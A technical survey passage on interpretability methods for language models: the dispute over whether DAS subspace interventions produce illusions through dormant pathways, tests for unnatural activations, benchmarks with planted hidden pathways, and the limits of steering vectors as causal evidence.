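The main experiment uses indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete *Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to* with *Anna*. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) had traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

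The variable is the position of the repeated name. Its value is "first" in the source, *Tom and Anna went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to*, and "second" in the base. Putting "first" into the base should make the name movers attend to the second name, so that the model writes *Tom*.

Makelov and colleagues measured success mainly by the gap between the model's scores for the two names, *Anna* minus *Tom*, which averages about 3.3. The fractional logit difference decrease is

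1 − (gap after the swap)/(gap before the swap).

It is 0% if the swap changes nothing and 100% if the swap makes the two names equally likely. Above 100%, the model gives a higher probability to the name that the swap should produce. Below 0%, the swap has made the original answer even more likely relative to the other name.

They used DAS to fit one direction to the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another to the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places.

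Makelov and colleagues used the nullspace test to check for a dormant pathway. They split each direction into a disconnected part, which lies in the null space, and a connected part, which is the remainder, and then swapped along each part alone. The direction relies on disconnected variation if the effect largely disappears when swapping along only the connected part, but not if most of the effect remains.

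| What the swap replaces | Fractional logit difference decrease | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
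| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping along the MLP direction removes almost half of the gap, swapping along only its connected part removes much less, and swapping the entire MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. The connected and disconnected parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the predicted equal mix.

A small change to the toy network reproduces this pattern. Let h₁ and h₂ be the neurons of an MLP, and let x also bypass them through the residual stream, so that the output is 2h₂ + x. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 still changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the connected part, h₂, leaves the output at 1, as does swapping both neurons.

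Other checks support the same reading. On ordinary sentences, the MLP's output hardly differs between the two name orders along the direction that the name movers read. After a swap along the MLP direction, it differs strongly, with the opposite sign. Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding the change each swap made in its output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. Since this direction can't have reflected anything the MLP had learned, the result is strong evidence that the layer's position is enough to produce such directions.

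The result also does not depend on using a single dimension. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the gap. Splitting every basis vector into its two parts gave a 200-dimensional subspace in which variation in one part could no longer drive movement in the other, and swapping that subspace removed only 17%. The same procedure in the residual stream removed 190% before the split and 200% after it.

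### Why the residual stream looks safer

Everything that earlier layers compute at a token position passes through that position's residual stream. A swap in the stream therefore overwrites what earlier heads wrote along the chosen direction, whereas a swap in the MLP leaves their signal in place and adds a competing one. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks like this one and checking the result by other means.

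They checked the residual-stream direction thoroughly. Without using DAS, they computed the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the DAS direction is 0.78, while random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.03. Swapping along this attention direction removes 111.5% of the gap. They also measured how much every head and MLP writes along the DAS direction. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal wrote different amounts for the two name orders. The components that write the direction and the components that read it were therefore all known before the search.

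The nullspace test is less exact here than in the MLP. Many later components read the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in it that all of them ignore, so the stream has no disconnected part. As a proxy, they counted a direction as connected if any of the three main name movers uses it to compute where to attend. This gives a 192-dimensional connected subspace. The DAS direction's component in that subspace has a length of 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for a random direction.

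The proxy depends on already knowing which heads matter, so a researcher could not use it to study a behaviour that nobody has traced. It is imperfect even when the heads are known, since the supposedly disconnected part still removed 13.9% of the gap, about as much as the connected part of the MLP direction.

In the version published at ICLR under the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) go further and hold that a direction at a full bottleneck can't be dormant and still affect the output, because no earlier component can activate it by a route that avoids the swap. But the hidden layer of the original toy network is also a full bottleneck, and the swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works there. Although no signal can bypass a swap at a bottleneck, a direction there can still combine variation the later layers ignore with a sensitivity they never normally use.

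### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers. They argue, on both conceptual and experimental grounds, that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that interpretability methods should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues' conceptual argument is that faithful directions can also fail the nullspace test. Inputs make activations vary along certain directions, and those directions need not avoid the null space of the weights that follow. A direction that carries the variable will therefore usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h₃ in the toy network, which everyone accepts as faithful. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2).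 They calculate that swapping from 5 into 1 along the connected part gives an output of only 1.8, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

The calculation contains an error. A swap needs a projection P, and vvᵀ is a projection only if v has length one. The connected part has length 0.45, so leaving it unscaled shrinks the swap's effect to a fifth. Scaled to length one, the connected part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the base. The activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does scale the parts, but they say that scaling makes the apparent illusion larger, when it actually makes the illusion disappear.

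The correction doesn't fix the test in this network, however. There is only one output, so the connected part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1). After scaling, the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same connected part as h₃ and also gives 5. Every direction with a connected part passes, so the test can't tell them apart. (Without scaling, the suspicious direction would give 2.6 and look better than h₃.) The test can detect a dormant pathway in the modified toy network and in GPT-2's MLP because the real signal there travels outside the layer under test.

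The observation about geometry still shows that a large disconnected part is not a fault in itself. Suppose the source and base differ by (4, 3), and later layers read only the second coordinate. The direction (0.8, 0.6) is mostly disconnected, but a swap along it shifts the second coordinate by 3, as does a swap along its connected part, (0, 1). When properly scaled, the nullspace test passes any direction that coincides with the natural difference between source and base, however much of that direction lies in the null space. The warning sign is that the effect disappears when only the connected part is swapped, which shows that this part hardly varies by itself.

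#### Is 4.2% a finding?

Wu and colleagues also deny that DAS found anything in the MLP. GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of these sentences right, but swaps along the MLP direction produce the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. By comparison, IIA in their Alpaca study stayed around 85%, even in demanding tests on changed prompts. They would read 4.2% as a failed search, which would mean the DAS result was not misleading. Their repeat of the experiment gave 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures.

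They add that the fractional logit difference decrease can make a trivial change look large. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the metric is about 50%, although the model's behaviour has barely changed. The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to this experiment, where the typical logit difference is 3.3 and the model favours the right name by about 27 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift.

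Makelov and colleagues defend their metric by arguing that models spread a computation over several components. A component that reliably removes half of the gap never flips the answer alone, but three such components together would. Results in the reply by Wu and colleagues support this defence. They fitted directions to single attention heads in layer 8, and each head scored 0%. Yet removing head 6 or head 10 from the full set lowered the IIA more than removing any other head, and Wang and colleagues had found that these heads are among those that write the signal. If a head can score 0% and still play an important role, the MLP's score of 4.2% can't establish that it plays none. The −8% for the whole layer and the result with random weights are better evidence against the MLP.

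An experimenter who reported only IIA would have dismissed the MLP direction immediately. Someone who ranks components by changes in score, as many circuit studies do, is more likely to be misled by it.

Wu and colleagues also object to using activation plots as causal evidence. Makelov and colleagues used such a plot to show that the disconnected part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders more clearly than the connected part does. Like any decoding result, the plot can't show what causes the output to change, but the results of the swaps don't depend on it.

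#### Directions fitted to one pair of facts

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and fitted a separate MLP direction for each pair. Swaps along these directions often changed the answer, for example from *Paris* to *Rome*. Swapping the connected part or the whole MLP had almost no effect.

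Wu and colleagues objected to this design because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair. Such a swap can only confirm the algorithm "return the source's answer", and many directions will satisfy that without generalizing to any other fact. This criticism is right about what the directions represent, but it is less damaging to the original argument that optimization can produce a convincing swap in a layer that doesn't store the variable. The ICLR version describes the effect as strongest when DAS overfits a small data set, which concedes part of the point. The objection doesn't apply to the name-position experiment, which was tested on new sentences.

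The factual-recall results also bear on model editing. ROME, an editing method, changes a fact by adding a matrix of rank one, abᵀ, to W_out. Hase and colleagues (2023) had found that this works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any swap along v from activation u_B into activation u_A, the edit with

a = (v·(u_B − u_A)) W_out v

and any b for which b·u_A = 1 has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. A layer with a dormant pathway can therefore be a good place to edit a fact without being the place where the model keeps it.

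### What remains in dispute

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the ICLR version and the reply. The two groups' measurements agree, with both finding the position of the repeated name in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues also trace how it gets there, measuring an IIA of about 11% in the stream entering that layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving it.

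Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about whether a direction that works through a dormant pathway is a mistake or a discovery. Wu and colleagues rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of its axes. The network then computes x − x + x. It holds two positive copies of the input and a negative one, and swapping either positive copy gives the right output. In this description, (1, 1, 0)/√2 is as real as h₃, and the theory of causal abstraction has no preferred axes, so it gives no reason to prefer either direction. Makelov and colleagues concede the point for the toy network and give another rotation in which (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the signal and h₃ is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

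For GPT-2, they think the choice is less arbitrary, because a rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. They admit that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out. But the effect also appears with random weights, and by their argument every MLP layer between the heads that write the signal and those that read it would need such a pair, which they find implausible. However, they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle the matter.

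Stating the claim precisely resolves part of this disagreement. The MLP direction gives some control over the output, but this is poor evidence that GPT-2 relies on this layer for the name's position in ordinary sentences, because the layer's output barely depends on the position in those sentences. This is true whether the direction is called latent structure or an illusion.

It is also unsettled whether swaps in the residual stream are safe. Huang and Hahn cite the advice to work there as one reason to trust their own swaps. Their stronger reason is that they choose subspaces that are nearly independent of each other, rather than ones whose swaps have large effects. In the modified toy network, the coordinates along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are both x/√2, so each fully determines the other, and a method that looks for independence would avoid splitting the space along those two directions.

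In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) treat dormant pathways as an extreme case of a more general phenomenon. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular directions one at a time add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. In the original toy network, the sum is exact. Swapping from 5 into 1 adds 4 to the output along (1, 1, 0)/√2, subtracts 4 along (1, −1, 0)/√2 and adds 4 along h₃, for a total of 4. Swapping one direction can therefore change the output more than swapping the whole vector only if the remaining directions change it in the opposite direction.

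This happens whenever DAS can increase the effect of a swap by tilting its direction away from the natural difference between source and base and towards the direction the output is most sensitive to. If source and base differ by (1, 0) and the output's sensitivity is (1, 1), swapping everything has an effect of 1, but swapping along the line midway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.21. In the dormant pathway case, the sensitivity is (0, 1), so swapping everything has no effect, but swapping along the midway line still has an effect of 0.5.

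On this account, the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 differs from the MLP direction partly in degree. It scores 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole stream, so it also exceeds the whole vector, but by a much smaller fraction of its effect. The evidence from the heads that write and read it shows that it carries the name's position, but not that the full 140.7% comes from mechanisms the model normally uses. In six language models with up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS directions in the residual stream had larger effects than the whole vector at most of the places they tested, including places where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect. Training DAS to match the whole vector's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess.

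*Parasite Features* accepts the reply's point that a swap using the null space isn't wrong in itself, but it describes a failure that needs no dormant direction, in which the subject's gender controls the verb's number. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but that nothing reads. A swap along the line midway between this neuron and the direction that sets the verb's number lets the recorded gender change the verb's number. A search for dormant directions would not reveal the problem, because the number direction is active on every ordinary sentence. The nullspace test would reveal it, because the added neuron is exactly disconnected. No direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream is exactly disconnected, so the test would again need a proxy there.

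## Interventions that create unnatural activations

A dormant pathway misleads an experimenter only when an intervention puts the model in a state that no natural input produces. Many interventions do this, including simple ones that involve no search for a direction. The unnatural part of the activation sometimes makes no difference, but it can also produce the expected answer through computation that the model never performs on natural inputs.

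### Natural parts, unnatural whole

A swap combines parts of two natural activations, and the model may never produce the result on its own. Satchel Grant and colleagues prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that all natural activations lie on a circle of radius r around the origin. If the base is (0, r) and the source is (r, 0), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), whose distance from the origin is √(r² + r²) = r√2. This point lies outside the circle, so no input produces it.

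Grant and colleagues show that if the natural activations form a convex set, swaps of arbitrary coordinates always stay inside it only if the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Swaps of a single subspace always produce natural activations only if every value that occurs in the subspace also occurs with every value of the rest of the activation. Grammatical number will often fail this condition because the rest of the activation usually holds the identity of the word. For example, swapping plural number into a sentence about *the author* combines a singular noun form with a plural value. The experimenter wants this mismatch because it separates number from the word itself, but the model may never have had to process it.

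The mismatch matters less when base and source are close together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study swaps of whole attention heads, but their algebra carries over to subspaces. Let δ_in be the difference between source and base inside the subspace, and δ_out the difference outside it. As Tanyel and Ayvaz found, the effects of the two separate swaps add up only approximately to the effect of replacing the whole vector. The size of the error, called the interaction, is at most

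‖δ_in‖ · ‖δ_out‖ · (the greatest curvature of the output between the activations involved).

If later layers respond linearly, the curvature is zero and there is no interaction. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads twice, once by swapping each head's output from an altered prompt into the original and once by swapping in the opposite direction. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 for agreement prompts that differed in one word, and at 0.509 for name prompts that differed more. This is a good reason to pick source sentences that differ from the base in little besides the variable.

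### How far common interventions move the activations

Grant and colleagues measured the shift in the residual stream for three kinds of intervention:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class means to an activation. They used it in Llama 3 8B to change which attribute the model links to which entity.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They used the same model.
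- For Boundless DAS, they used the Alpaca price task from Wu and colleagues.

The main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. All three interventions produced activations that were further from a set of natural activations than a second natural set was, even though these methods often change behaviour as intended.

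A separate measurement supports the result for autoencoders. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) reports the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets, between reconstructions and natural activations. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two sets of natural activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.91 and 2.60. An experimenter who edits one feature of a reconstruction therefore starts from an activation that is already unnatural, even though reconstruction isn't supposed to change anything.

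### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues use "divergence" for any departure from the natural activations. They consider it harmless if later computation ignores it, at least for claims about how the model behaves. The simplest case is a shift in the null space of the next layer's weights. Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that the model uses. Suppose the number coordinate is 1 in short singular sentences and 3 in long ones, with −1 and −3 for plurals, and later layers use only its sign. Swapping −1 from a short plural sentence into a long singular one gives a combination that no input produces, since long sentences always have 3 or −3. Later layers still treat it as plural, just as they would treat −3.

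Pernicious divergence recruits a hidden pathway, which is any neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Its input is h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), and its three hidden units compute

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

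where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is positive. There are two natural inputs of class A and two of class B, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B inputs should turn them into class A.

| Input | h | Hidden units | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
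| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first case, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Mean of the A inputs | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Both edits succeed, but the answer comes entirely from u₃ in the first case, which is inactive on every natural input, and from u₁ in the second, which also produces the answer on natural class A inputs. An experimenter who looked only at the answers could not tell these cases apart.

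Grant and colleagues note that projecting the edited activation onto the region between the two class A inputs removes the first flip, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural part caused it. There is reason to doubt this, because the projection in the table lands exactly on the mean of the A inputs, which the network doesn't classify as A either. The same projection undoes the second edit, which worked through a natural unit. As with mean ablation, the mean may be a state the model never produces.

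An experimenter can also miss a hidden pathway because it changes nothing in the contexts tested. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal that favours a third answer, C. With a signal of 0.7, the edit to the first class B input appears to work perfectly. With a signal of 0.8, the edited network answers C, although a signal that weak never produces C on natural inputs.

Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the claim. In Che and Li's terms, an edit that works through u₃ is evidence of control, because it changes the answer, but not of use, because the network never uses u₃ to recognize a natural member of class A.

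### A loss that keeps swaps closer to natural activations

One remedy is to penalize divergence while DAS is learning its subspace. For each swap, the algorithm specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. Let c be the average of natural activations with exactly those values. If the base is a singular sentence in the past tense and the source is plural, c averages plural sentences in the past tense. The counterfactual latent loss pulls the swapped activation h′ towards c:

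L = L_DAS + ε · [½‖h′ − c‖² − ½ cos(h′, c)],

where ε sets the strength of the pull and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Grant and colleagues added this term to Boundless DAS on the Alpaca task. At small values of ε, divergence fell and the IIA did not.

They then restricted the loss to the parts of h′ and c inside the learned subspaces and tested it on artificial activations with ten classes. DAS trained on this loss alone produced an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had an IIA above 99%. The subspaces it learned also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in how well the subspaces transferred.

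Lower divergence doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The loss penalizes harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and its target c is an average, so it can have the same defect as the mean of the A inputs in the table. Instead of using an average, Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. Their method adds noise to an edited activation and then removes it in steps, which moves the activation towards natural ones. This made steered text more fluent at the same strength of steering. However, the correction can also alter coordinates that the experimenter meant to hold fixed, which is a drawback when testing a subspace claim.

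### Planting pathways to get a known answer

We can't check a method that claims to detect swaps that succeed for the wrong reason in an unmodified model, because nobody knows which swaps those are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues *The keys near the cabinet* with *is* or *are*. In the gender task, it continues *The king from Paris said that* with *he* or *she*.

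Each pathway consists of units that read the input x of a later MLP layer along some direction w and compute

a = ReLU(w·x − b).

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of w·x on any benchmark prompt, so a is 0 on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes w·x past b turns the unit on. Half of the directions lie where natural activations vary most, so an intervention can turn those units on by overshooting the natural range. The other half lie where activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. Pushing w·x one standard deviation past its largest natural value typically shifts the gap between the two answers' scores by about 3.

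The pathways come in four types, which differ in where the unit's output goes:

- Silent pathways write directly to the residual stream through new units.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each neuron within its natural range.

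In the first three types, at least some individual neurons behave in ways they never do on natural prompts, so examining neurons one at a time reveals these pathways. In the in-range type, only the combination of values is unnatural. Grant and colleagues give a small example, although they doubt that such combinations are common in practice. Their network computes h₁ − h₂ + ½(h₃ + h₄), and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input. Swapping h₂ from the source (3, 3, −1, −1) into the base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the output from 1 to −1, the source's output. Each of these four values occurs on natural inputs, but the combination does not because h₁ and h₂ differ.

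Liu and Chen label an intervention by running it again with the planted pathways switched off. If it produces the expected answer only with the pathways on, they count it as a wrong-mechanism success. For example, a swap might put *are* ahead of *is* by 3 with the pathways on, but *is* ahead by 1 with them off. They use a looser label, "pathway-dominated", when the pathways supply more than half of the winning margin, even if the answer would have been the same without them.

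The study ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, location and pathway type, including some without planted pathways. The interventions include replacing the whole vector, mean-difference patching and several forms of DAS. Some edits are up to five times as large as the natural difference between the classes.

### Distance from natural activations is a poor detector

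To check for unnatural activations, experimenters usually compare edited activations with natural ones at the place of the edit. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of where Gemma 3 27B stores its confidence in an answer. The edited activations had cosines above 0.99 with the unedited ones, and their lengths changed by at most 10%. Kumaran and colleagues describe both as well within natural variation, but this is not quite right for their stronger steering edits. Those edits had cosines of 0.992–0.995, while at least 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of about 0.997 or more. Cosine is also too coarse to reveal much when activations from unrelated inputs are already this similar. Their better evidence is that equally large shifts at the next token position had no effect on confidence. This makes it unlikely that the effective edits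 worked through general disruption, but it doesn't show that they used the model's ordinary computation.

In the planted-pathway experiments, distance at the site detected wrong-mechanism successes very poorly. Liu and Chen took only the successful interventions and used AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well each detector separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC below 0.5 in all four models (0.21–0.46), so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

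An activation's distance from natural activations also can't show whether the divergence is harmless or pernicious. In a small artificial network, a distance threshold low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93–100% of harmless shifts in the null space.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a partial solution: isolating the unnatural part of an edited activation, adding it to other natural activations and checking whether the output changes. The test worked well in the artificial network, but its AUC in the language models ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. The unnatural part may change the output in other contexts even if it did not determine the answer in the original one.

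### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen therefore look at what happens after the edit. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of the answer's margin disappears when later neurons have to stay within their natural ranges:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and sort them by answer. For each answer, record the range of every neuron in the later MLP layers at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
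2. Run the intervention. Note the model's answer and the gap between the scores of the two possible answers.
3. Run the same intervention again, but move any later neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives input from layers already clamped.
4. Measure how much of the gap the clamping removed, and divide by the median gap on natural prompts. If clamping left the gap unchanged or widened it, the score is 0.

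Suppose the median gap in natural sentences is 4, and a swap puts *are* ahead by 5. If clamping reduces the lead to 1, the HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the unnatural neuron values added as much to the lead as the full gap in a typical natural sentence. A shift in the null space leaves all later neurons unchanged, so its HPC is 0.

A variant of the test can detect some unnatural combinations. Before clamping, it projects each layer's neuron values onto the main directions of variation among the 30 nearest natural examples with the same answer. The table gives the range of average AUCs across the four models and two tasks.

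| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC with clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways are unsurprising because clamping a silent unit to its natural range of 0 switches it off, which is almost the operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen call these cases sanity checks and treat the in-range pathways as the real test. On the in-range pathways, clamping alone scored 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Adding the projection raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 for agreement in Qwen, but scores stayed near chance for gender in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

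Results from a single configuration are also noisy. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUC of the clamping test fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

In the same benchmark, Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained visible pathways, which it could use as shortcuts. On the gender task, 81–100% of DAS's successful swaps were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and the type of pathway. An IIA computed from such swaps would provide almost no evidence about how the model itself chooses the pronoun.

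Results varied more on the agreement task. Pathways dominated at most 7% of DAS successes in GPT-2, which has a strong number signal of its own. They dominated 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. These shares depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways, because gradient descent follows whichever route lowers the loss most easily. In-range pathways were harder to exploit and dominated 6–25% of successes on the gender task.

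They also trained a restricted DAS, which must find a direction orthogonal to the 32 leading principal components at the site and to the direction DAS found in the unmodified model. The variable is most likely to be in these excluded directions, and if they contain the whole natural signal, any success must come from somewhere else. On the gender task with visible pathways, restricted DAS still succeeded in 8–26% of cases on average, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, it succeeded in 16–24% of cases in the Pythia models, but only 20–51% of those successes were pathway-dominated. Some of the natural number signal apparently lies outside the excluded directions, so success after an exclusion isn't enough by itself to show that there is a hidden pathway.

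A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers prevented most of ordinary DAS's false successes in GPT-2, the only model where Liu and Chen tried it. On the gender task with visible pathways, the share of successes that were pathway-dominated fell from at least 98% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, this penalty acts on the neurons that respond to the swap. It did not help restricted DAS, whose remaining successes were still 92–100% pathway-dominated, because excluding the natural signal left little else to find.

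### Unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways show what DAS can exploit, but not how often models contain such pathways naturally. To test this, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models and counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For whole-vector swaps, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

Restricted DAS gave equally clean results in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded in 24–33% of cases on average with only the first principal component and the ordinary DAS direction excluded. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that these models spread the variable over more directions than the restriction excluded.

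Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one principal component excluded, 49 of the 154 successes of restricted DAS on the agreement task had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. All of these cases occurred at the final token in layer 20, where whole-vector swaps produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes. The swaps probably did not activate normally silent neurons, since the neurons involved are active on natural inputs, but they did push those neurons outside their usual ranges.

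Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the right label for them. Later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself, which would make the answer seem to depend on unnatural values more than it did. Still, a researcher who used restricted DAS to argue that Qwen stores number in a second place would first need to rule out that the result depended on unnatural values.

The low rates elsewhere are good evidence only against visible pathways. In tests with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism through a visible pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used it through an in-range pathway. An unmodified model could therefore pass the test even if many of its successful swaps relied on unnatural combinations.

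HPC can also miss pathways that run through attention or other token positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen examined only every second MLP layer after the site. They also measured natural ranges on the same sentence templates they used for the interventions, so the test may flag a neuron for reaching a value that is routine on other text.

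## Testing a subspace at the values it naturally takes

Liu and Chen's clamping test checks for unnatural values after an edit. An experimenter can also avoid unnatural values, at least within the subspace, by writing in only values that the model produces there on ordinary inputs. Che and Li designed tests of sufficiency and use on this principle and applied them to published features. One feature that had a strong effect when steered had little detectable effect at its natural values.

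### Steering

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd,

where d is a direction of length one and α sets the strength. Unlike a swap, steering shifts the coordinate along d by α from wherever it was. Experimenters often raise α until the behaviour changes, and nothing in the method keeps the coordinate within its natural range.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used steering to study how models decide whether to answer a factual question. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that are active on films, cities, songs and basketball players for which Gemma 2 2B gets every tested fact wrong. Adding the best feature to the chat version of the model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. The steering strength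 α was between 400 and 550, around twice the length of the whole residual-stream vector.

This is good evidence that the direction can control refusals but weak evidence that the model normally uses it to do so, because such a large edit may act through hidden pathways. Ferrando and colleagues also removed the direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which greatly reduced refusals. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses the direction, but it sets the coordinate to zero everywhere instead of to the value that a known entity produces.

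A steering effect is also weak evidence of which direction the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically distinct vectors, including ones with orthogonal perturbations, had equivalent effects on behaviour in two models. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), part of the effect comes from a feature's neighbours, because features in crowded regions need a smaller α to produce refusal. How well a direction detects a property also doesn't always match how well it steers the model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated invented entities from real ones perfectly but barely steered the model, while a refusal direction steered it but was a weak detector.

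*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts are countable, so their activations form a countable set in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one activation almost never lands exactly on another. However, the result holds for tiny steering vectors as well as huge ones, so it can't distinguish a harmless edit from a misleading one. Comparing the edited coordinate with its natural range is more informative.

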